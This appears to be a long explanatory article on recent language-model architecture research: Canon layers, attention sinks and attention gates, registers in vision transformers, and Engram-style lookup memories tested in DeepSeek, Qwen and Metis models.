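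Comparisons like this can overstate a new design's advantage if its inventor tunes it more carefully than the baseline. Allen-Zhu searched for good learning rates for every model and trained each one at the best two or three. Models with and without Canon layers were trained on the same data in the same order. The ordinary 8-billion-parameter transformer scored 2.5 points higher across ten benchmarks than one Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget, so it does not look like a weak baseline.

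The table gives the results at 8 billion parameters. The first column averages 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, including MMLU. JRT tests whether a model can answer questions from a passage in the prompt, and BabiLong tests whether it can use facts scattered through irrelevant text. Each figure is the better result from two learning rates, so a row can combine results from two runs.

| Model | Average of 13 tests | MMLU | JRT | BabiLong | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) |
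|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 66.9 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 51.3 | 9.60 |
| Transformer with Canon | 67.7 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 55.3 | 9.19 |
| Mamba2 | 67.3 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 39.2 | 9.36 |
| Mamba2 with Canon | 67.2 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 42.3 | 9.32 |
| Gated linear attention | 67.6 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 9.47 |
| Gated linear attention with Canon | 68.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 9.22 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 68.0 | 63.1 | 61.3 | 42.7 | 9.38 |
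| Gated DeltaNet with Canon | 68.2 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 9.20 |

The gains for transformers are small but consistent. In every setting, the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them on the 13-test average, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Allen-Zhu's earlier runs on 100 billion tokens had shown no clear gain, because differences between random seeds were larger than the effect. The new runs used more tokens and better data, and Allen-Zhu cannot tell which made the gain visible.

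Allen-Zhu also expresses the gain as a reduction in training data. At 8 billion parameters, the transformer with Canon layers first matched the ordinary one's final MMLU score with about 28% fewer tokens, which Allen-Zhu rounds to 30%. The reduction was 32% at 3 billion parameters and 25% at 1.3 billion, or 37% in the 2-trillion-token runs. These figures depend on how the curve is read, because MMLU accuracy can move by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints. At 8 billion parameters, smoothing the curve gives a reduction of 25.5 to 28.1%, and moving the target score by a point either way gives 26.5 to 33.9%. At 1.3 billion, the same shift in target gives 21 to 46%.

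The saving in training time is smaller than the saving in tokens, because each step takes longer. With Allen-Zhu's first implementation, steps took about 13% longer, so a 30% saving in tokens reduced training time by only about 20%. Better code has since reduced the overhead to 2 or 3%.

The transformer comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Canon layer, because the Canon models also change the positional encoding. Ordinary Llama models apply rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, to every dimension of an attention head. The Canon versions apply it to only a quarter of the dimensions, because Canon layers had worked best with this reduced encoding in the small tests. The change probably matters most for texts longer than those in training. With 5,000 tokens of background text, ordinary transformers retrieved a stated fact at most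 2.6% of the time, compared with 27 to 70% for the Canon versions. Allen-Zhu attributes this difference to both the reduced encoding and local mixing. Linear models have no explicit positional encoding, so their gains are better evidence that the layer itself helps.

Allen-Zhu is the only author of both papers, so one person devised the synthetic tasks, the layer and the large test of its value. A replication by someone else would therefore be especially useful. Anyone with the computing budget could do one, because the recipes for all 64 models and the weights of the 16 transformers are public.

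### Local mixing inside more elaborate designs

The linear models raise a question about what their more elaborate parts do. Gated linear attention fades its old memory and adds the new key-value pair. Gated DeltaNet uses the delta rule, which first looks up what the memory already returns for the new key k and then stores only the difference from the new value v:

S(t) = α S(t − 1) + β (v − α S(t − 1) k) kᵀ

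Here α controls fading and β the strength of the update. In the earlier example of linear attention, the memory was (4, 7). Suppose α and β are both 1 and we store 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8). The memory already returns 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 8 for this key, so the rule stores −3 instead of 5, and the memory becomes (2.2, 4.6). The new key now returns 5, whereas plain addition gave 13. The older keys are still wrong, returning 2.2 and 4.6 instead of 4 and 7.

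To compare the two memory rules fairly, Allen-Zhu gave the models equal memory and divided their parameters the same way. Both are improved versions with a smaller output gate, which frees parameters for the rest of the layer. All the linear models already contained one short convolution, and the Canon versions added Canon layers at the other three places.

Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet led gated linear attention on the 13-test average at every size, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. With them, the two were within 0.3 points, although Gated DeltaNet kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu infers from scores and loss curves, not from examining the trained models, that much of what the delta rule contributes to benchmark scores is short-range mixing, which Canon layers provide with less computation. This fits what Arora, Rathi and colleagues found by intervening inside Mamba,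 where a short convolution performed part of the function that people might have credited to the state-space memory.

Canon layers barely changed Mamba2's average score at 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell by 2.3 points at the smaller size. Allen-Zhu had changed this model to match the others, halving its usual number of Mamba2 layers and adding feed-forward blocks, so the result may not hold for the standard version. For gated linear attention, the saving in tokens shrank from 62% at 1.3 billion parameters to 40% at 3 billion and 24% at 8 billion. Transformers showed no such decline, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend for much larger models.

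### Skills that the benchmark averages hide

Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers has the best 13-test average in the table, but it is unreliable at a task that looks trivial. The model has to find one person's birth year in a prompt that contains five people's birth years, spread through unrelated Wikipedia text. Without the Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, transformers still scored at least 99.5%, but linear models scored between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters fell to 68%, while both transformers of that size stayed above 97%.

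As in the small tests, memory size does not explain the gap, because each block of the 8-billion-parameter linear models can hold about a million numbers. Allen-Zhu does not know whether these models fail to store the facts or fail to read them back. Common long-context tests miss the problem because they hide one odd sentence, such as one stating a "magic number", in ordinary prose. At 500 tokens, all the models scored at least 99.4% on such a test, probably because the sentence stands out.

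No model reliably passed the two-step test that Allen-Zhu's smaller models had failed. In this test, a model must work out one person's birth year from that of someone born in the same year, and guessing would score 33%. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared with 500 tokens of background text. All were base models without further training and had at most ten tokens for the answer, so the result doesn't apply to models that write out intermediate steps.

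Allen-Zhu's small synthetic tasks had already revealed the gap in retrieval, at between a hundredth and a thousandth of the cost per run. The tasks also ranked architectures on multi-step reasoning, but that ranking remains unconfirmed because nearly every large model was still guessing.

Allen-Zhu discovered Canon layers by experiment, training models on the synthetic tasks. They built on an earlier idea called uniform attention, in which heads average nearby tokens with equal weights. Short convolutions were already common in linear models. A Canon layer can perform the function of the previous-token head that an induction head relies on, but this accounts for little of the benefit. In the synthetic tests, Canon layers in the first block alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain in multi-step reasoning, and most of the gain came from later blocks. Even Canon layers with fixed random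 weights gave large gains.

### Why softmax attention produces sinks

Attention gates address a different oddity. In many transformers, heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is. The cause lies in the softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into weights. If s(j) is the score of position j, its weight is

w(j) = exp(s(j)) / (exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + …)

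The weights always add up to one, so a head must distribute all of its attention even if the text contains nothing relevant to its function. Suppose four tokens have values that, reduced to single numbers, are 0, −1, 3 and 4. With equal scores, each token has a weight of 0.25 and the head adds 1.5 to the running vector. Lowering all four scores by the same amount changes nothing, because the weights depend only on the differences between them. But if the first token's score is 6 higher than the others, its weight is 0.993, the rest have about 0.0025 each, and the head adds only 0.015. The first token is then an attention sink, a position that receives most of the attention but contributes almost nothing. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

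Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models must form attention sinks to solve some tasks. In the task studied, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears and zero everywhere else. This imitates real heads, such as one in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token. If a one-layer model spread its attention over ordinary tokens when it should output zero, it would have to shrink their values to almost nothing, and then it could not compute their average when the trigger appeared. As its error approaches zero, its attention to the first token must therefore approach one at every position without a trigger. In deeper models, at least one layer must form a sink at some position. A model can solve the same task without a sink if its attention replaces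 the softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to one.

Results from trained language models are consistent with the theory. One variant adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. In the example, scores of −6 for all four tokens would then give weights of about 0.0025 and an output of 0.015, so no sink is needed. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that this change reduced attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%. It also reports that sinks do not form if each weight is computed independently of the others.

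### A gate designed for heads that do nothing

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, approached the problem through quantization, which stores activations as small integers to save memory and energy. A few huge activations make it imprecise. If 256 levels must cover the range from −735 to 735, they lie about 5.8 apart, and most ordinary activations round to zero.

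Bondarenko and colleagues looked for the source of such outliers in BERT, an early language model. More than 97% occurred at separators, full stops and commas. Attention heads in those layers gave these tokens nearly all their attention, and the tokens had very small values, so the heads changed almost nothing. A softmax weight can approach zero but never reach it, so the researchers inferred that training keeps pushing these tokens' scores further above the rest. They also inferred that, because a normalisation step before attention limits the size of its inputs, the preceding feed-forward block has to produce enormous activations to make the scores differ enough.

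They designed two remedies from this explanation. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and cuts off the excess, so a weight can be exactly zero. The other is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes for each head and token and multiplies by the head's output:

output = gate × (w(1)v(1) + w(2)v(2) + …)

In the four-token example, a head with equal weights and a gate of 0.01 adds 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015, as little as the head with a sink adds.

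Both remedies worked on BERT. The largest activations fell from an average of 735 to 39 with the gate and 22 with clipping. After 8-bit quantization, perplexity was 1,294 for the ordinary model, 4.65 with the gate and 4.52 with clipping, compared with 4.49 for the ordinary model at full precision. On a small version of OPT, a generative model, clipping made quantization worse, which Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version, the gate reduced quantized perplexity from 990 to 30, but perplexity at full precision rose slightly, from 12.13 to 12.21. The explanation led to a component that made models easier to compress, but there was no sign that it made large ones better at predicting text.

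### Registers in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta's DINOv2 did poorly with a method that finds objects from a model's internal features, although its predecessor had done well. About 2% of DINOv2's output patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These long vectors came mostly from plain background areas and appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes.

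Probes showed that these outliers contained less information about a patch's position than ordinary patch vectors did, but more about the whole image. A linear classifier could identify a patch's position 42% of the time from an ordinary patch vector, but only 23% of the time from an outlier. On a test of identifying aircraft models, classifiers scored 79% when given one outlier and 17% when given one ordinary patch. Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn to recognise uninformative patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image, losing the local detail.

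The remedy was to give the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and that it discards at the end. The outliers disappeared from the patches. In DINOv2, accuracy on the ImageNet classification test rose from 84.3 to 84.8%, the score for labelling each pixel rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and success at finding objects in one standard collection rose from 35 to 55%. A second model, OpenCLIP, gained almost nothing and became slightly worse at finding objects. Here, too, the explanation came before the design. Researchers had already used similar tokens in translation models, but the analysis gave them a reason to try the tokens on images.

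Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the outliers to fewer than ten neurons in OpenCLIP's feed-forward blocks. When they copied these neurons' highest activations to a chosen patch and set their activations to zero at all other patches, the outlier moved to the chosen patch. They then added one blank token to a trained model and moved the outliers there. Without retraining, this raised DINOv2's pixel-labelling score from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as for a version trained with registers. Its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 86.3%, compared with 86.7% for the version trained with registers.

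Simply switching the neurons off lowered OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs the outliers somewhere. Jiang and colleagues' evidence is stronger than probe results alone because they intervened on the mechanism. It also shows that understanding a mechanism can make changing the architecture unnecessary.

### A gate found by trying thirty variants

Two years after *Quantizable Transformers*, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested the gate on a much larger scale. Qiu, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, had studied a design that uses gates to choose among several versions of an attention head. The design still helped when they left only one version to choose from, so the gate itself had to be useful. They then compared more than 30 variants, with gates at five points in the attention block.

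The experiments used dense models with 1.7 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel feed-forward networks and sends each token through only a few, so these models used about 2.5 billion parameters per token. The table shows results for mixture-of-experts models after 400 billion tokens of training.

| Gate | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on the first token |
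|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.8 | 46.7% |
| On each head's output, a separate value for every entry | 5.761 | 60.8 | 4.8% |
| On each head's output, one value per head | 5.792 | 60.1 | 7.3% |
| On the heads' outputs, shared by all heads | 5.801 | 60.1 | 30.1% |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 5.820 | 59.2 | 29.7% |
| On each head's output, limited to values from 0.5 to 1 | 5.900 | 60.1 | 45.1% |
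| On each head's output, the same for every input | 5.917 | 59.0 | 36.4% |

The best gate adds 201 million parameters, but adding the same number through extra heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953. A gate with one value per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and does nearly as well as the best gate. Gates helped little when applied to the queries or keys, or after the heads' outputs had been combined.

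In the dense models, Qiu, Wang and colleagues shrank the feed-forward blocks to keep the total number of parameters equal. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised MMLU from 59.1 to 59.6. The perplexity improvement was about half what the same architecture showed after 400 billion tokens, although the learning rate and batch size also differed. The gate helped more with difficult training settings. In a deeper model trained on 1 trillion tokens, a high learning rate made training collapse without the gate. With the gate, the model reached a perplexity of 7.078 at that rate, compared with 7.363 for the ungated model at a lower rate.

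The table shows that removing sinks can't fully explain why the gate works. The gate limited to values between 0.5 and 1 can't switch a head off and leaves the sink almost intact, yet it achieves nearly half the improvement in perplexity. The gate shared by all heads achieves 85% of it with 30% of attention still on the first token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues propose that the gate also helps by adding a nonlinear step between the value matrix and the matrix applied to the head's output. With only an average between them, the two matrices can do no more than a single, rather restricted matrix, whereas a nonlinear step allows more complex computations. In support of this, normalising each head's output without a gate lowered perplexity to 5.847.

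Removing sinks may matter more for long texts. When the team stretched models trained on 32,000 tokens to handle 128,000, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-context test, and the ordinary one scored 31.7. Before stretching, their scores at 32,000 tokens were almost equal. The team suggests that sinks adapt badly to the altered positional encoding but offers no rigorous explanation.

Here the trial came before the explanation, even though Bondarenko and colleagues had derived much the same component from an explanation in 2023. Their account predicted smaller outliers, and the large runs confirmed this, with the typical maximum activation falling from 1,053 to 94. It did not predict a better language model, which the Qwen team found only by comparing variants at scale.

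### What replaces a sink

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), much of the same team, later asked why models do worse when their outliers are simply removed. They argue that outliers control the size of the other entries. Most transformers normalise the running vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries. This division leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, but it shrinks each 1 in (10, 1, 1, 1) to about 0.2. One huge entry can therefore shrink all the others, much as a sink reduces a head's output.

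They tested this on models with 2 billion parameters. Capping activations at 100 made training collapse. In models with attention gates, training stayed stable even with a cap of 10, and the final loss was only slightly higher. If a gate can do what the outliers do, a second gate after the normalisation step should also help. Adding one lowered the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The explanation of one successful gate suggested the next, so the two orders can alternate.

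Removing a sink can also create another. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from broadcast sinks, which send the same substantial update to many positions. The two have similar attention patterns but different values. In trained vision transformers, zeroing the value of a do-nothing sink hardly changed the final patch vectors, while zeroing the value of a broadcast sink changed them considerably.

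Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had much less effect, so the broadcast in the tested heads was largely the same for every image. This complicates the idea of registers as storage, because the whole-image information that probes find in an outlier may not be what these heads pass on.

Fesser and colleagues then trained vision transformers with different remedies. A gate eliminated the do-nothing sinks but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. The team had also designed a separate pathway for shared information, with a training penalty for carrying that information through attention. The pathway was based on a careful explanation backed by interventions, but by itself it reduced ImageNet accuracy from 60.2 to 54.9%, while halving the number of broadcast sinks. Adding a gate raised accuracy to 60.6%, slightly below the 61.0% for the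 gate alone, although the combination scored highest on two tests of pixel labelling.

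## Lookup memory, from an observation about early layers to a released model

A lookup memory is a large table of learned vectors. A language model uses the last few tokens of the text to choose which vectors to fetch. The best-known version, Engram, was introduced in January 2026 and grew out of an observation about how trained models process names. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designed Engram, compared a model containing it with another of equal size, and then built it into a model that anyone can download. Since then, another team has emptied the memories of two released models to see what the models lose, and one developer has reported that a similar memory did almost nothing.

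### How a model works out a name

The last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" is "Wales", which by itself refers to a country. To identify the person, a model has to combine that token with the ones before it. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) traced this process through the layers of Vicuna 13B, an open chat model, by having the model describe its own activations.

They ran the model on the name and saved the running vector at "Wales" after a chosen layer. They gave the model a second prompt, which listed three unrelated subjects with a short description of each and ended with a placeholder, "x". They replaced the placeholder's vector with the saved one at the same layer and let the model continue the text. The second prompt never mentions Diana, so any information about the name had to come from the saved vector.

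The model described a country in the United Kingdom when given the vector from layer 1 or 2, and a country in Europe when given the one from layer 3. Layer 4 produced a title for queens and other female sovereigns, and layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. The model named Diana only when given the vector from layer 6, and it included her dates and a remark about her humanitarian work. Over six layers, the vector at "Wales" had incorporated the rest of the name from right to left.

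Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with 400 names, half popular and half obscure, and compared the model's descriptions with Wikipedia's. The match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined, perhaps because traces of the placeholder in earlier layers interfered with later swaps. The match was much worse for obscure names than for popular ones.

The layers after the swap still run and can add facts the model has learned, so the vector from layer 6 may only identify Diana, while later layers supply her dates. That hardly matters for finding out when the model identifies her. Turning this observation into a design is harder, because the six layers a model takes to work out a name aren't necessarily wasted. Each may also do other useful work on the same vector.

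### How Engram works

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reproduce the Diana example and go further, arguing that a model's early layers work out common names it could simply look up, and that a lookup would free those layers for reasoning. Earlier designs also used tables of vectors for short token sequences, but mostly added the vectors to the input embeddings. The paper's design, Engram, adds them inside the network, where the model's current state can control how much of each entry it uses.

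Suppose the model has reached "Wales" in "Princess of Wales". Engram first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which reduces a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%, to about 99,000. Engram then takes the last two tokens, "of Wales", and the last three, "Princess of Wales".

There are about 10 billion possible pairs of 99,000 tokens and nearly a million billion triples, far too many for each to have its own row in a table. Engram therefore uses a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any sequence into a row number. Some sequences inevitably share a row. To help distinguish them, Engram has eight tables of different sizes for pairs and eight for triples, and fetches one row from each. In a toy version, each sequence has a number, and its row is the remainder after dividing that number by the size of the table. Sequences 30 and 100 share row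 2 in a table of 7 rows, but they have rows 8 and 1 in a table of 11 rows, so the model can tell them apart by using both tables.

Engram joins the 16 fetched rows into one memory vector, e. This vector is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so it may not suit the context, and shared rows add noise. A gate deals with both problems. Two learned matrices turn e into a key k and a value v, and the gate compares the key with the running vector h:

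k = W_K e

v = W_V e

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

output = α v

Here d is the number of components in h, norm rescales a vector so that the root mean square of its components is one, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gate α opens when the fetched entry points in the same direction as the model's current state and closes when it points the opposite way. If we ignore some learned scaling, the number inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between h and k. With d = 2,560, as in the largest models that Cheng and colleagues trained, a cosine of 0.1 gives a gate of 0.994 and a cosine of −0.1 gives 0.006. A cosine of zero, meaning the vectors are unrelated, gives 0.5.

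A short convolution then mixes in the gated values of a few earlier tokens, and Engram adds the result to the running vector before the layer's attention block. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can work them out in advance and fetch the rows from ordinary memory instead of the scarce memory on its graphics processors. With a table of 100 billion parameters stored this way, models processed text at most 2.8% more slowly.

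### Tests against models of the same size

Almost any model improves with more parameters, so Cheng and colleagues added the memory without increasing the model's total size. Their baseline was a mixture-of-experts model, in which most experts are idle for any given token. They removed some experts and reallocated those parameters to the memory, keeping the computation per token fixed as well.

They varied the split between experts and memory in models with 5.7 and 9.9 billion parameters. Validation loss was lowest when the memory had 20 to 25% of the idle parameters, and it rose on either side. In the larger model, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts only to 1.7109 near the best split, which lowers perplexity by about 1.4%. With only 40% of the idle parameters in experts, the model still did about as well as the baseline. With fewer, it did worse, because a table of fixed entries cannot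 replace computation that depends on context.

Cheng and colleagues then trained two larger models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from, and the other had 55 experts and a memory of 5.7 billion parameters. The memory lowered the validation loss from 1.634 to 1.622. The last two rows of the table show results from tests on long texts, which they ran after further training on texts of up to 32,768 tokens.

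| Test | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about people and works, many obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Finding several facts in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |
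| Tracking variables through a long text | 77.0 | 89.0 |

The model with the memory scored higher on all 27 short-text benchmarks. Each design had a single run, so any one gain could be partly due to chance, but gains on all 27 are hard to dismiss. Surprisingly, reasoning improved more than factual recall, and the PopQA score barely changed. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory frees the rest of the network for harder work.

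As a control for the long-text tests, they stopped the Engram model's pretraining early, when its loss matched that of the finished baseline, and gave both models the same long-text training. The Engram model still scored 97.0 on finding several facts and 87.2 on tracking variables, so its advantage on these tests doesn't come only from being better at predicting text. It did slightly worse than the baseline at finding a single fact, scoring 97.6 against 100.

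The Qwen team repeated the fixed-size comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), with a less encouraging result. The U-shaped curve appeared again, with a loss of 1.202 without memory, 1.197 with 25% of the parameters in the memory and 1.201 with 50%. But the lower loss at 25% did not consistently improve benchmark scores. MMLU fell from 68.3 to 67.7 and BBH from 65.7 to 65.5, while MATH rose from 46.0 to 46.6. The Qwen team trained on 300 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 69 in DeepSeek's large pair. Longer training may have allowed the experts to learn what the table would have supplied, although neither team tested this.

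The memory did help when the Qwen team added it without removing any experts. With a medium-sized table, the loss fell from 1.585 to 1.541 and the average of nine benchmarks rose from 45.4 to 47.9. A table four times as large lowered the loss further, to 1.526, but most scores had stopped rising, though those on Chinese knowledge tests kept improving. Extra rows need almost no computation and can be stored in cheap memory, so this comparison may matter more to a company choosing a design.

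An average score can also hide losses on individual problems. *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026) tested such memories on biology and chemistry problems with two families of models, and found that the memories corrected some errors and introduced others.

### Whether the memory frees the early layers

Cheng and colleagues examined their models' internals to find out why the memory helped. They used the logit lens to measure how far each layer's prediction was from the model's final one. The distance was smaller with Engram, especially in the early layers, so the model came close to its final prediction after fewer layers.

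They also compared the two models' layers using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is high when inputs that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other. At the last tokens of names, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the baseline. They concluded that adding the memory is equivalent to making the network deeper.

These analyses support part of that claim. The two models had the same training, so the change in the early layers must come from exchanging experts for memory. But neither analysis shows that this change caused the better reasoning scores. A table that supplies hints about the next token at layer 2 will bring early predictions closer to the final ones, whether or not the later layers use the spare capacity. The similarity analysis also covered only names, where a lookup should help most.

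Removing layers is a more direct test, since a model that has gained effective depth should need fewer of them. Zheng, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Lngram*. They trained models with 2 billion parameters on 35 billion tokens, using plain experts, Engram, and their own variant, which looks up codes computed from activations instead of tokens. Across five benchmarks, Engram beat plain experts by an average of about 0.8 points, and the variant beat them by 1.4. The comparison is not exact, because the memory models used up to 10% more parameters per token. However, a 23-layer version of the variant still beat the plain-experts model with fewer total and active parameters. This result is consistent with extra effective depth, but also with a memory that simply stores information efficiently.

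Studies disagree about where in the model to put the memory. If memory helps mainly by saving the early layers work, it should work best near the start. Cheng and colleagues found this in a 12-layer model, where layer 2 was the best single position and deeper ones were worse. In the Qwen team's experiments, the position hardly mattered. A memory at layer 25 lowered the loss to 1.541, the same as one at layer 2, although its average benchmark score was half a point lower. By layer 25, a model should already have identified Diana, so the Qwen result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the additional stored information, wherever it enters.

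### The memory in two released models

DeepSeek adopted Engram in a model it released in September 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in the memory. Two memory modules, in layers 2 and 15, look up sequences of two, three and four tokens. Each module uses 24 tables of about 16 million rows each.

DeepSeek dropped the short convolution, one of the original components, because the gain did not justify the added complexity when running the model. In its earlier experiments, removing this part had made little difference. It also replaced Adam, the usual optimizer for the tables, with one that takes less memory and worked better in its tests. The same model introduced new forms of attention and a new division of the network into two halves, so its benchmark scores are weak evidence of how much the memory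 contributes.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, has 125 billion parameters and a related memory of 51 billion more. The memory is a single module in layer 2. It looks up sequences of two and three tokens, doesn't merge similar tokens and keeps the convolution. The Qwen team chose layer 2 so that the computer could fetch the rows while the first layer is running.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Gate Decide*, tested what these two models lose without their memories. As part of their work on compressing the tables, they set every row to zero and left the rest of each model unchanged. In the table below, NQ-open consists of questions people typed into a search engine, and CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU.

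| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, memory intact | 52.39 | 39.55 |
| PopQA, tables set to zero | 15.63 | 26.65 |
| Change on TriviaQA | −14.37 | −9.74 |
| Change on NQ-open | −9.34 | −5.18 |
| Change on CMMLU | −8.12 | −4.51 |

DeepSeek's model lost 70% of its accuracy on PopQA and Qwen's lost a third. DeepSeek's model still wrote well-formed answers, but the facts in them were wrong. The gate values were consistent with this. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", a gate in DeepSeek's model was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly named Anthony Burgess, but it named Ellen Gilchrist after Chen and colleagues compressed the tables to about one bit per number.

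Chen and colleagues estimated the memory's influence from the gates and the sizes of the fetched vectors. Across 4,000 questions, rows for common token pairs served about a third of the pair lookups in the first module but accounted for under 4% of that influence. Compression did the most harm to answers about obscure subjects. In this model, then, the memory acts largely as a store of facts about rare names rather than the shortcut for familiar phrases that was originally proposed. Someone can therefore erase many facts without changing the main network, which is relevant to removing hazardous knowledge.

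### Dependence and benefit

The drop of 36.76 points measures how much the finished model depends on the memory, not how much the memory adds to the model. During training, the model learned to store facts in the memory. A model trained without one would have stored at least some of those facts in its experts, but the tables were zeroed after training, when the experts could no longer learn them.

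DeepSeek's earlier experiments show that a model can depend on a memory much more than it benefits from having one. When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram in a trained model, it kept 29% of its TriviaQA score and 81 to 93% of its reading comprehension scores. Their large Engram model scored 50.7 on TriviaQA, so a fall to 29% would leave about 15. A model of equal size trained without a memory scored 48.8. Switching off Engram would therefore lower the score by about 36 points, although training with it raised the score by only 1.9.

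Switching off a component also puts a model in a state that never occurred in training, which can itself hurt performance. Cheng and colleagues give this as a reason to focus on the two extremes, facts and reading comprehension, and to be cautious about tasks that mix several skills. Measuring the memory's benefit requires training a second model without it, which is very expensive at the scale of the released models.

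A safer inference is that if a model performs just as well with its memory removed, the memory wasn't contributing to its answers, although it may still have influenced training.

### A memory whose gates closed

Such a case appeared in October 2026. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) describes Metis-1.6, a pair of models that a single researcher built from scratch. The larger, Logos, has 10.2 billion parameters, and the smaller, Praxis, has 2.9 billion. Both run all their layers twice for every token. During pretraining on 805 billion tokens, they also had lookup memories modelled on Engram, with 1.77 billion parameters for Logos and 0.60 billion for Praxis.

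Pretraining left the gates nearly closed, with an average value between 0.0001 and 0.0031 at every point where the memory fed into the network. Later training raised the average to 0.014 at most. When Vollmer deleted the memory from Logos, the error on pretraining text went from 0.733898 to 0.733894 bits per byte. On text from later training stages, the loss of the released version fell by 0.0006. The model's top choice for the next token changed at about 2% of positions, so the memory had some effect, but not a useful one on average. Average loss might not reveal a benefit limited to rare names, but such a benefit is unlikely with gates this small. Vollmer released both models without the memory.

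Vollmer offers two explanations. The first is that the memory was redundant. Most Metis layers are Mamba-2 layers, whose short convolutions already mix nearby tokens, and two such layers come before the first lookup. Redundancy cannot fully explain the result, because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has short convolutions in most of its layers, including the one before its memory. Yet its gates stayed open, and it loses a third of its PopQA accuracy without the tables. A convolution can also combine neighbouring tokens without storing any fact about the combination.

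The second explanation is noise from shared rows. Each table in Logos had about 1.7 million rows, roughly a tenth as many as in DeepSeek's released model, which meant that many more sequences had to share rows. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) tested the effect of sharing by giving the most frequent sequences their own rows, without increasing the total number of parameters. The loss did not consistently improve, which weakens Vollmer's explanation but does not rule it out, because the model was small and rare sequences still shared rows. Cheng and colleagues also found that Engram lowered the loss with tables ranging from 258,000 to 10 million slots, which suggests that the size of the Logos tables was not in itself a fatal problem.

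A difference in the gate may matter more. Engram compares the model's state with a key computed from the fetched entry. The Metis gate compares it with a fixed learned vector u and adds a learned constant b:

gate = σ( h · u / √d + b )

This formula does not include the fetched entry, so the gate can respond to the context but not to whether the entry is useful or has been spoiled by a shared row. If many entries are noisy, training can most easily reduce the harm by lowering b, which suppresses all of them. Cheng and colleagues found that Engram's gate was one of the three parts whose removal hurt most, so a weaker gate could plausibly explain much of the failure.

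The optimizer also complicates the result. Vollmer had configured AdaMuon, but the training program never read that setting and used plain Muon for most weight matrices. A mismatch in names sent all the attention matrices to a third optimizer, AdamW. Muon also treated five separate matrices in each Mamba-2 layer as if they were one. These errors lasted throughout pretraining, and Vollmer warns that every conclusion about the architecture depends on them. The memory tables had their own optimizer, with a learning rate twice that of the main network, whereas Cheng and colleagues used five times. It's hard to say whether any of this pushed the gates towards closing.

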